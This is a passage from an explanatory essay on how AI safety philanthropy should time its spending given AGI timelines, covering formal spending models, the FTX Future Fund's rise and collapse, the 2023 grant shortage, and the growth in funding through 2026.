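The word "spending" can also be misleading, because a grant that trains a researcher leaves the donor with less money but may leave the field with more capacity for decades. Some defenders of giving now argued that, measured by the field's capacity, the best recruiting and training grants had returned more than the stock market. According to *Movement building and investing to give later*, donors should spend money on such grants now if it can win new supporters now but won't be able to later. Ord's case for recruiting first relied on the field growing in this way.

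### A two-period example

A small model shows how the chance of AGI changes the best plan. Suppose donors have *M* dollars. They spend *s* now and invest the rest at a return of *r*, to spend in a second period. AGI arrives before the second period with probability *p*, in which case the remaining money is useless. The value of the work in each period is the square root of the spending, so four times the money buys twice the value.

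The expected value is

*V* = √*s* + (1 − *p*) √((1 + *r*)(*M* − *s*))

At the best split, moving one more dollar from the second period to the first changes nothing. Setting the derivative of *V* with respect to *s* to zero gives

1 / (2√*s*) = (1 − *p*) √(1 + *r*) / (2√(*M* − *s*))

Multiplying both sides by 2√(*M* − *s*) and squaring gives

(*M* − *s*) / *s* = (1 − *p*)² (1 + *r*)

and therefore

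*s* / *M* = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)² (1 + *r*))

Let *r* be 0.5, which is about 4% a year over ten years. If *p* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + 0.81 × 1.5), so the donors should spend about 45% of their money in the first period. If *p* is 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 1.5), or about 73%. With no chance of AGI, they should still spend 40% in the first period, because the first projects in each period are the best ones. They should split the money equally between the two periods when *p* is about 0.18.

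Donors who spend 45% when *p* is really 0.5 get about 4% less value than they could have, and so do donors who spend 73% when *p* is really 0.1. Moderate errors lose little value because, near the best split, the last dollar does almost as much good in either period.

Forecasts from 2026 lead to very different spending plans in this model. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures put the chance of AGI within ten years at a little under 20%, in which case donors should divide their money about evenly. The Metaculus median of November 2030 for a "general AI system" implies a chance well over 50%, in which case donors should spend at least three-quarters of their money in the first decade.

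### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a model in 2021 to test the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending. It treats all donors to AI safety as one fund, which decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Dickens used log-normal distributions for when AGI will arrive and how much research will make it safe, with long tails of very late dates and very large amounts. If the fund has bought enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the benefit equals the logarithm of the fund's remaining money. Otherwise everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

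The best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and to begin a few decades before the median arrival date. For a median of about 2050, spending peaks at around 3% of the fund a year. For a median a century away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. The highest rate in any scenario is 5% a year, which the fund spends for the first decade when the median is only ten years away. If AGI still hasn't appeared by then, the rate falls to 1% to 2% a year.

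So the intuition holds, but the low rates depend heavily on the value the model assigns to leftover money. In an earlier version, which only minimised the chance of extinction, optimal spending was far higher each decade and sometimes took the whole fund. One commenter thought the earlier version more sensible because, if safe AGI leads to an enormously valuable future, a few billion leftover dollars hardly matter. Dickens replied that the world after AGI was too uncertain to say, and that the newer version was a harder test of the intuition because it gave donors a reason to save. That is a fair defence if the only question is whether timelines matter, but it makes 5% a poor guide to how fast donors should spend. Cook, who helped build the next model, later guessed that money most likely won't be useful after AGI and that donors should give more aggressively.

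Another commenter asked about people, since AI safety seemed to be short of labour more than money. Dickens tried treating the fund as a stock of labour that could either do research or recruit. With 1% of the labour the problem was expected to need, a 20% return on recruiting and a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan in the model was for everyone to recruit until 2050, then to move about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This is Ord's argument in its most extreme form, and it leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives before anyone has started the research. The plan still came out best because early research by so few people would almost certainly fall short anyway. Dickens wasn't sure the calculation handled labour correctly.

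### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer reached a much higher figure in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in October 2022. They also imagined one fund controlling all the money for AI risk. The fund can buy research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the ability to affect how companies and governments develop AGI, for example through personal connections or by getting policies passed.

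The model tracks three stocks, money *M*, research *R* and influence *I*. Each year the fund spends *x* on research and *y* on influence. With the default values filled in, the yearly changes are

*M*′ = *rM* − *x* − *y*

*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *c* · *y*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

In the first equation, money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents in the other two equations produce steep diminishing returns, so doubling research spending in a given year adds only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence adds only 15% more influence. Research fades by 3% a year as AI methods change. Influence fades by 25% a year, but having some makes it easier to gain more. The factor *c* stands for competition, because a dollar buys less influence as more people try to influence AI developers. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought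 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*, in which each can partly replace the other:

*S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3)

If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance that it goes well is

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness achieves little at first, then a lot around *S*₀, then little again, and *l* sets how steep the middle is. The fund chooses its spending to maximise *U*, which weights *Q* by the probability *p*(*t*) that AGI arrives in year *t*, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes:

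*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

In the model, money matters only for the research and influence it buys, and money left over when AGI arrives is worth nothing. The main results also assume no last-minute spending.

Cook and Corlouer solved this for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of it going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the improvement in *U* over a plan that always spends 4% a year. The bottom row has ranges because the write-up gives different figures in different places.

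| | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%, gain 38% | 18%, gain 18% | 15%, gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%, gain 39% | 12%, gain 15% | 10%, gain 12% |
| Hard | 35%, gain 12% | 6–8%, gain 6% | 5–9%, gain 2% |

These gains are relative, so a 15% gain over the 4% plan would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. The best plan was usually only 5% to 15% better than spending exactly what the fund earned each year. Cook and Corlouer first reported gains of 15% to 50% over the community's projected spending, but later lowered them to 5% to 35%.

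They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% of their AI money a year, based on Coefficient Giving's $80 million of spending on AI risk in 2021 and the assumption that at least a sixth of its roughly $18 billion was meant for AI. If the true share had been a twentieth, $80 million would have been about 9% of the AI money, close to the model's recommended rate for several of the longer timelines.

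### Why the models disagree

With a median AGI date around 2030, the optimal spending rate is 5% a year in Dickens's model and 25% to 35% in Cook and Corlouer's. One reason for the difference is that leftover money has value only in Dickens's model, which gives the fund a reason to save.

The models also differ on how well rushed spending works. Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the fund can wait and buy a huge amount late, and the only danger is that AGI comes first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, tripling a year's research budget yields only about 39% more research, so spreading the spending over many years works much better than rushing at the end. Influence also keeps getting more expensive, which is another reason not to leave spending until the end.

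The recommended percentages are also less drastic than they look, because Cook and Corlouer's fund grows so fast. A fund that grows by 20% in a year and spends 12% of its starting value ends the year 8% larger. They based the 20% on the growth of effective altruism's money since 2015, and the fund's starting $4 billion on a total that still included FTX. With slower growth, the model's recommended rates were lower, though still above 3%.

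In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that allowed nearly all the inputs to vary, including investment returns. In this simulation, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are much closer to Dickens's. Together the models support spending more than 1% a year, and probably more than 3%, but we can't tell from them whether the right rate in 2022 was 6% or 30%.

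Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modeled how much a fund loses by planning for the wrong AGI date, using one set of timelines with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. At medium difficulty, a fund that had planned for 2039 could improve its results by 35% to 40% by switching plans if the shorter timeline was right. A fund that had planned for 2027 could gain about 20% by switching if the longer one was right. But moving from a 40% to a 60% belief in the shorter timeline made very little difference. As in the two-period example, only large errors about timelines do much harm, and a funder who gives both possibilities real weight doesn't need to change plans with every new forecast.

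### Adding people to the model

In those models, money is the scarce input and can buy everything else. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021) describes a model by Nuño Sempere and Trammell that tracks people separately from money. Members of a movement can do direct work, recruit others, or earn to give. Money can pay for direct work or recruiting, or stay invested. Members who leave or die have to be replaced.

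The main result applies to a movement that is "patient", meaning that

*δ* < *r* − *γη*

Here *δ* is the yearly discount rate (including the risk of catastrophe or of losing the money), *r* is the return on investments, *γ* is the growth of labour productivity, and *η* measures how quickly the returns to direct work diminish. Under reasonable assumptions about recruiting, a patient movement eventually stops growing and keeps fixed shares of its members in direct work and recruiting. Spending on both keeps growing, but at different rates, so nearly all the money ends up going to one of them. If recruiting is the better way to turn money into labour, the movement reaches what Sempere calls a "Ponzi-esque" state, in which almost all its spending goes to recruiting.

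Earning to give gradually disappears in this model because, as money accumulates, members do more good by working directly or recruiting. In March 2020, Trammell had argued that earning to give was still very valuable, because the ratio of money to people would fluctuate and donors could invest until money was scarce again. He changed his mind about that argument because of the model, which supports Todd's view that a growing surplus of money lowers the value of earning to give, except for people who are much better at earning than at anything else.

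*Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2021), an unfinished draft from March, found that a movement should usually end up putting almost all its labour into either direct work or recruiting. In the November version, the shares of labour settle at fixed levels and the spending becomes lopsided instead. The draft allowed the movement to hire outsiders at market wages, and small changes like this one can reverse the advice about how to divide labour.

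The model's biggest limitation for AI safety is that it describes the very long run and has no AGI date. The draft's example uses *r* = 6%, *γ* = 3% and *η* = 1.1, so the right-hand side of the condition is 2.7%. If the only reason to discount were a constant 2.7% yearly chance of AGI making further work pointless, the median wait for AGI would be about 26 years. With these numbers, anyone whose median is shorter isn't patient in the model's sense, and the result about phasing out earning to give no longer follows.

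### When spending should peak

Cook and Corlouer's second model comes closer to the choice between recruiting and direct work. In this model, the community has a single stock of capacity, made up of people, skills, trust and money. It can let this capacity grow or use some of it up on urgent work, which they call "crunching". Crunching helps immediately, but its benefits halve in about a year and a half. The community should use up 5% to 10% of its capacity a year if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, and no more than about 3% a year for now if the median is 2040 or 2050.

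In every case, the heaviest crunching began after the most likely year for AGI. One commenter found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it meant the model was wrong, but it follows from the assumptions. Urgent work that fades quickly is useful mainly if AGI arrives soon after it, so its expected value depends on how likely AGI is at that time and how much capacity the community has by then. Around the most likely year, the chance of AGI barely changes from one year to the next, but capacity is still growing by 20% or more, so waiting another year still increases the work's expected value.

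The most likely year for AGI can also be much earlier than the median, because these distributions have long tails. A log-normal distribution that starts in 2022 and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2075 peaks around 2033. Starting to crunch in the late 2030s would then be after the most likely year but more than a decade before the median.

The result is harder to accept in practice because it depends on the community growing by at least 20% a year for a long time, and on a probability curve whose shape leaves almost no chance of AGI in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer noted that giving those years more weight would raise early spending. With a median of 2030, holding back most of the effort until after the most likely year also means betting that nothing important will be decided before then.

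### Absorptive capacity

None of these models includes a realistic limit on how quickly a field can grow. Spending 12% of $4 billion each year would mean $480 million a year, six times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI risk in 2021. At Todd's $100,000 per worker, that would pay for 4,800 people, at a time when all of effective altruism had about 7,400 active members. Some of the money could have gone to computing power or to academics outside the movement, but someone would still have had to find and assess the projects.

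Cook and Corlouer used exponents that make each extra dollar less useful than the last. The exponents are the same every year, whether or not the field has had time to prepare, a limitation that Cook and Corlouer acknowledged. They thought that funders lacked both large projects worth funding and people to assess applications, and that grants for building capacity could make later money go further.

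The two-period example can include this effect. Suppose that training mentors and grantmakers would make second-period spending *k* times as valuable as the same spending now. The best first-period share becomes

*s* / *M* = 1 / (1 + *k*² (1 − *p*)² (1 + *r*))

With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, the share was 73%. If *k* is 2, it falls to 40%, the same as with no chance of AGI and no improvement in capacity. So a field that can double the value of its money by preparing should save much of it, even with a 50% chance that AGI arrives first. But somebody has to pay for the preparation, which may cost little compared with the money it makes useful. Funders who only wait will face the same shortage of mentors and grantmakers later.

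A commenter on the Cook and Corlouer model argued that something in it had to be wrong, because lowering the standard for grants far enough to reach the recommended spending rate seemed like a terrible idea. The model assumes an endless supply of projects that get gradually worse, but funders may already have been supporting everything that looked worthwhile. Careless spending could even do harm, for instance by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance.

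Trammell, who reviewed the model, thought its general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but he thought its errors were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One error involved a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the fund spend its savings quickly. The model gave this late spending a different value depending on whether money was counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. The error doesn't affect the main results, which don't use the fire alarm, but Cook later wrote that he had never computed corrected results for the version with the fire alarm.

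### What one donor can infer

The 12% a year is a target for all funders' money combined, so it doesn't mean the engineer with $200,000 should donate $24,000 this year. Her savings are far too small to move the total. If the other funders are spending less than they should, the next dollar does more good now than later, so she should give the whole $200,000 now. If they are spending too fast, she should save all of it. Cook thought actual spending was so far below the best rate that extra giving made sense on both short and medium timelines.

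With their model's default inputs, Cook and Corlouer found that adding 10% to the fund, or $400 million, raised the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. At that rate, $200,000 would add about 7.5 in a million to that chance. This estimate depends on every guess in the model and assumes a planner who spends the money perfectly.

Other donors may also react to what she does. Trammell pointed out that someone who controls only part of the money is in a strategic game with the other donors, which a model of a single fund can't describe. Cook thought a single fund was a good enough approximation, because most people who give to AI safety want the same thing. But suppose the engineer pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving then keeps $200,000 it would have spent, so total spending this year doesn't change, and she has in effect added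 her savings to a large foundation's investments.

An engineer who wants her donations to speed up spending has to find something the large funders would miss or reach too late. Todd thought medium-sized donors could often do this, because Coefficient Giving didn't cover every problem and often couldn't make small grants to individuals. The timing of other people's gifts also matters, and became central in 2026, when donors had to decide whether to give before Anthropic's newly rich employees did. In 2021 or 2022, an engineer who knew a promising researcher who needed a year's salary had a good reason to give at once. If she knew nobody like that, a higher recommended spending rate didn't help her, because she faced the same shortage of good projects as the large funders and had less time to look.

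## 2022 to 2024: the FTX money, its loss and the shortage that followed

In February 2022, the founders of FTX began giving money away on a large scale through the Future Fund, which supported projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX went bankrupt that November. By mid-2023, funders who had struggled to find enough good AI safety projects were turning some away for lack of money.

### The Future Fund

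Nick Beckstead, formerly of Coefficient Giving, ran the Future Fund with four colleagues, including Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours. According to the EA Forum's page on the fund, they planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and possibly as much as $1 billion, which would have been more than twice what the whole effective altruism movement had been spending in a year.

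By late June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead and colleagues' *Future Fund June 2022 update* gives figures for three ways of choosing them.

| | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

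AI received about 15% of the money. The fund also helped AI safety indirectly by giving $34 million to effective altruism groups and $10 million to programmes for exceptional people, since some of their recruits might later work on AI.

The fund gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to make grants on its behalf. A regrantor found a project and recommended a grant. The fund's staff then checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually approved the grant within 72 hours, and paid the recipient. The fund also paid each regrantor, partly according to whether it later chose to support projects the regrantor had started. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* explains that the program was meant to find people with good ideas the fund would miss, especially people without easy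 access to money.

Regranting was partly a way around a shortage of grantmakers. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of the projects were new to the fund. But over half the regrantors had made no grants by June, so giving people budgets didn't always make them active grantmakers.

The open call was less successful. It ran for three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Beckstead's team had hoped to hear from technology founders who sympathised with its aims but worked on other things, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the movement or working on the same problems. One commenter fairly objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. The result still fits Todd's view that people able to start good projects were scarcer than money.

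### How plentiful money changed people's plans

The fund made it much easier to leave a job or start a project. Regrantors made more than 30 grants, from $1,450 to $175,000, for training or changing career, and more than 20 small grants for students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. A summer course in machine learning and AI safety received up to $490,000 for up to 100 students. In biosecurity, one regrantor read a law student's paper and offered to fund him full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he took it instead of a job at a law firm.

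Other funders were growing too. The Long-Term Future Fund approved 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, as Bergal (2023), its departing chair, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In June 2022 the fund gave $316,000 to MATS, then a new eight-week programme, according to Bergal's *April 2023* grant report.

Public advice also became more ambitious. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that the effective altruism movement could fail by supporting harmful projects or losing what was valuable in its culture, or by being too timid and wasting the opportunity. He thought timidity was harder to notice and perhaps the more likely failure, and he recommended "judicious ambition". 80,000 Hours republished the essay.

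Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought the new money was very good overall, but worried that lavish spending could look self-serving and attract the wrong people. Rosenfeld also argued that the money gave people a financial reason to agree with the movement's ideas and made everyone more dependent on the judgement of a few grantmakers. In September, Klee (2022) argued that donors should slow down because fast spending would draw opportunists and could do active harm.

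These were mostly predictions about incentives, with little evidence of how many applicants were insincere. The Future Fund's staff thought few of their regrants looked wasteful, though they said in June that it was too early to tell. Rosenfeld's worry about depending on a few people came closest to what went wrong, except that the weak point was a donor.

### The collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and had basic questions about the integrity of the business that had funded them. They also warned, in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022),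 that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August as part of the bankruptcy process, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023). An organisation could therefore lose both the next instalment of a grant and the one it was already using to pay salaries.

Coefficient Giving had no money in FTX, but it now had many more applicants. Its capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. In November, it paused most new commitments in what it called its longtermist areas, which were AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. It still made some urgent grants and honoured existing commitments.

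Coefficient Giving lifted the pause around the end of the year and explained its new standard in *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023). Its staff had ranked nearly all their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. About 40% of Coefficient Giving's own grants, by dollar value, would clearly have met the new standard. Another 30% would have met it under certain conditions, such as not taking long to investigate. These figures cover all three areas, so they don't show how many AI safety grants would have failed.

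Even with a higher standard for grants, Coefficient Giving expected its longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

Coefficient Giving based its budget on a rough version of the calculation in the spending models. At a 5% real return, spending 8% of the starting capital every year would exhaust it in about 20 years. Coefficient Giving chose a level of spending that could roughly double before reaching that pace, which implies about 4% a year. At that rate, the capital would be larger after ten years unless spending rose. This is reasonable if AGI is likely to arrive around 2050, but very cautious if it arrives around 2030. Coefficient Giving had seen attempts to estimate the ideal standard more formally, but didn't trust them enough to overrule its staff's judgement.

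Commenters on the November announcement disagreed about what to do for FTX's grantees. One argued that Coefficient Giving should spend more for a year or so. Each extra dollar should do more good than usual, the commenter reasoned, because the people and projects were still there and FTX's staff had already assessed them. Another replied that FTX's approval didn't prove a project was good, and suggested three months of support to help people from weaker projects find something else.

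### Why money became the limit so quickly

The first of those commenters had identified the mechanism. A fortune held in one company can be lost in a week, but researchers, who take a year or more to train, are still there after the donor is gone.

Suppose the research group from the earlier example has its $8 million budget and a full team of thirty juniors. If a donor fails and the budget drops to $6 million, the group can pay only 23 of them. The other seven are already trained, so the next $150,000 would employ one of them immediately. The group has gone from talent-constrained to funding-constrained without getting worse at research or recruiting.

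Training people also creates later demand for money. MATS accepted about 60 people for summer 2023, and McAleese estimated the cost at less than $1 million. By late 2024, more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which estimated a typical stipend at $100,000 a year. If 40 of the 60 asked for six months' support at that rate, they would need $2 million, at least twice the cost of training all 60. A funder who pays for training without planning for graduates' grant applications will soon see a shortage of money.

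The AI safety researcher John Wentworth wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked people and projects to fund, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. He was relying mostly on word of mouth. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an overview from late 2023, quotes him and adds that two other funders had received roughly 500 and 600 applications and funded a low proportion. It also notes that many of the rejected projects may not have been good enough.

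FTX's collapse only partly explains the reversal that Wentworth noticed seven or eight months later. By very rough estimates, the field had already grown from about 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022. By 2023, AI was also attracting far more public interest, and funders had a clearer idea of what to support, such as tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. These changes would have increased the demand for grants even if FTX had survived.

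### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage

The Long-Term Future Fund's published figures show what happened to small grants. They cover all its work on the long-term future. McAleese estimated that about two-thirds of that work was AI safety in 2023. The last column comes from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
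|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 | 825 |
| Grants approved | 34 | 263 | 159 |
| Share approved | 16% | 30% | 19% |
| Money approved | $1.3 million | $9.1 million | $6.3 million |

The fund considered about 75 applications a month in the final period, almost the same as in the year before, but approved about a third fewer grants each month. Its managers said they had raised their standard for lack of money, first at the end of 2022 and then several more times until about September 2023. The approval rate alone is poor evidence of a shortage, because it was even lower in 2020, and McAleese records rates of 19% and 54% in two rounds in 2021.

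In August 2023, Linch Zhang (2023), one of the fund's managers, appealed to donors. The fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, to cover $1 million a month in grants and $200,000 in total for running costs. It expected about $700,000 from individuals. Coefficient Giving had agreed to add $2 for every dollar donated, up to $3.5 million, which would bring the total to about $2.1 million and leave a gap of about $4.1 million.

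Other managers described the gap's effects. Oliver Habryka said that many MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research, and that their applications were urgent and better than usual. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and half of the AI safety projects in a batch he had assessed, far more than the fund could afford. The Long-Term Future Fund later gave examples of promising requests it had turned down, including one for $25,000 from someone with machine-learning experience who wanted to continue alignment research on a chess-playing language model.

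FTX was only part of the cause. Coefficient Giving, which had provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, was replacing its regular grants with the temporary match because both organisations wanted the fund to be more independent. Individual donations had also fallen, which Zhang attributed partly to FTX and partly to a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency.

That August, Habryka thought that the next $430,000 from donors, or $1.3 million with the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Our engineer's $200,000 would have covered almost half of the donors' share. With the match, her gift would have looked three times as large as it was, but according to EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, the matching money would probably have gone to other longtermist grants anyway.

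The worst of the shortage was over quickly. By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which became $3.3 million with the match. Zhang no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months, though it could still use more. By spring 2024, the fund's standard for grants had fallen back to its early 2023 level.

The fund was also short of people to assess applications. Its managers typically worked on it for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. Bergal wrote that the fund had become much less reliable since FTX collapsed. There were more applications, each decision was harder because applicants had fewer alternatives, and at least one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath. Better-paid or full-time managers might have helped, but Bergal doubted that people doing good research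 should take on this extra work. The managers eventually closed the fund, and EA Funds started a new one for early-stage work on powerful AI.

### How far the shortage extended

McAleese's survey of AI safety funding, first published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025, counts work on reducing risks from advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as privacy and fairness. From funders' grant databases, he estimated that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. He noted that this could be too high if FTX never paid some of the grants.

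The survey also estimates companies' spending on safety research, which didn't depend on donors. McAleese multiplied the estimated size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture by the cost of an employee, and got about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The inputs are rough. Researchers at these companies could keep working when FTX failed, so the shortage mainly affected independent researchers, students and small nonprofits.

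An early version of the survey projected that the main effective altruist funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape* says spending probably fell, but disputes the 30% figure because the projection seemed to underestimate Coefficient Giving's grants. It also estimates that effective altruism as a whole had several hundred million dollars a year less than people had expected in 2022, though most of that money would have gone to causes other than AI safety.

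McAleese thought the field was short of more than one thing. If employers only want exceptional researchers, talent is scarce almost by definition, but if they accept a lower standard, the lack of money matters more. Money can also pay for training, so an apparent shortage of talent may result from a shortage of money. MATS was cheap to run and had 460 applicants for roughly 60 places in summer 2023. To McAleese, this suggested that the scarce people were those who could mentor researchers or start a similar programme.

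Even so, some training programmes were still short of money at the end of 2024. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2024) named MATS among several that could use extra money to host more fellows, though he expected each additional fellow to add less. Other parts of effective altruism had enough. In November 2024, *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) reported that EA Funds' separate fund for building the movement could cover the applications it was getting. By May 2025, that fund was short of money too.

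### Was it a mistake to expand?

One possible lesson is that AI safety should have grown more slowly. The Future Fund's open call found few new founders, so there was already a limit to how much money the field could use well. People who left secure jobs for short grants took a risk they may not have understood, and they had far less to fall back on than the donors. Following Klee's advice to slow down would have left fewer of them without an income.

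But the people trained during the boom remained useful. The Long-Term Future Fund paid one independent researcher, Logan Smith, $40,000 every six months for two years. He and his collaborators used a method called sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features inside language models. Zhang and colleagues considered such work, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, though a senior figure in the field told them that Anthropic's version was much more valuable. They also believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers. Even if Anthropic's version was much more valuable, a field that had waited until its funding was secure would have had fewer such people to hire when grants grew again.

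A more accurate lesson is that the field relied too much on one donor, but it had no easy alternative. The movement had only two very large sources of money, and refusing FTX's share would have left the field even more dependent on Coefficient Giving. The donors' fortunes also tended to fall together. FTX failed in the same year that Meta's shares dropped and smaller donors lost money on cryptocurrency, so having several rich technology investors would have protected the field less than one might expect.

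The avoidable mistake was to treat a fortune on paper as money already set aside for grants. Part of Moskovitz and Tuna's money was already in foundations, whereas the Future Fund depended on a business that could fail. A funder that wants people to change careers can set aside several years of support before they leave their jobs. Grantees can keep reserves, although these wouldn't have fully protected anyone who received money in FTX's last three months.

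Trammell had suggested that donors could save for shortages like the one in the summer of 2023, when someone with savings could fund good researchers whom larger funders were turning away. But if our engineer had kept her $200,000 in cryptocurrency or technology shares, she might have lost much of it in 2022, when other donors lost money too.

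## 2023 to 2025: funding grew and grantmakers became a limit

Philanthropic funding for AI safety recovered quickly from the shortage of 2023. It roughly doubled in 2025 and was on course to triple in 2026. Some organisations still couldn't raise the money they needed, yet Coefficient Giving, the funder with the most to give, reported having too few grantmakers.

### The yearly figures

Estimates of total funding cover slightly different things. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives the funder's commitments to technical research, security and field-building from 2024 onwards. The *AI safety funder bulletin* covers 13 funders, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

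| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $33 million | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | no figure | under $30 million | over $60 million | $200 million target |
| All funders in the bulletin | no figure | no figure | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion expected |

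The 2023 figure for Coefficient Giving is a narrower count of AI safety grants in its public database, so part of the increase from 2023 to 2024 comes from a change in definition. The later figures are commitments, some of which fund several years of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row covers every cause it supports, though 86% of its 2025 funding went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

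The last row adds up the bulletin's entries. It includes $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, the total for two of its funds in the public database. The sums count some money twice because some funders give through others, and the 2026 sum includes targets that funders may miss. Longview has since taken down the page that gave its target.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much larger total. It puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The 2024 total would then be $450 million to $750 million, two to three times the combined 2024 figures in the table. The estimate presumably includes more donors or a wider range of work.

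Funding for AI safety clearly grew. By Coefficient Giving's own figures, which use one definition from 2024 onwards, it committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to the field in 2017 at about $9 million. AI safety funding also seems to have grown while funding for effective altruism as a whole did not. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) found a steady fall in the movement's grants after 2022, although data added later changed some of its conclusions.

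Government spending is harder to break down by year because governments tend to announce multi-year programmes. In April 2023, the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Coefficient Giving. The UK institute later set up the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. In 2026, two US agencies were offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

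Companies' spending on their own safety teams is the least certain part of the total. The rough estimate of $32 million for 2023 is a poor guide to later years because the companies have grown so much. The companies' grants to outside researchers were small compared with philanthropic funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a fund of just over $10 million in October 2023 and distributed most of it in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI announced another $10 million in December 2023.

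Larger sums appeared in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. By November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

### Why some groups were still short of money

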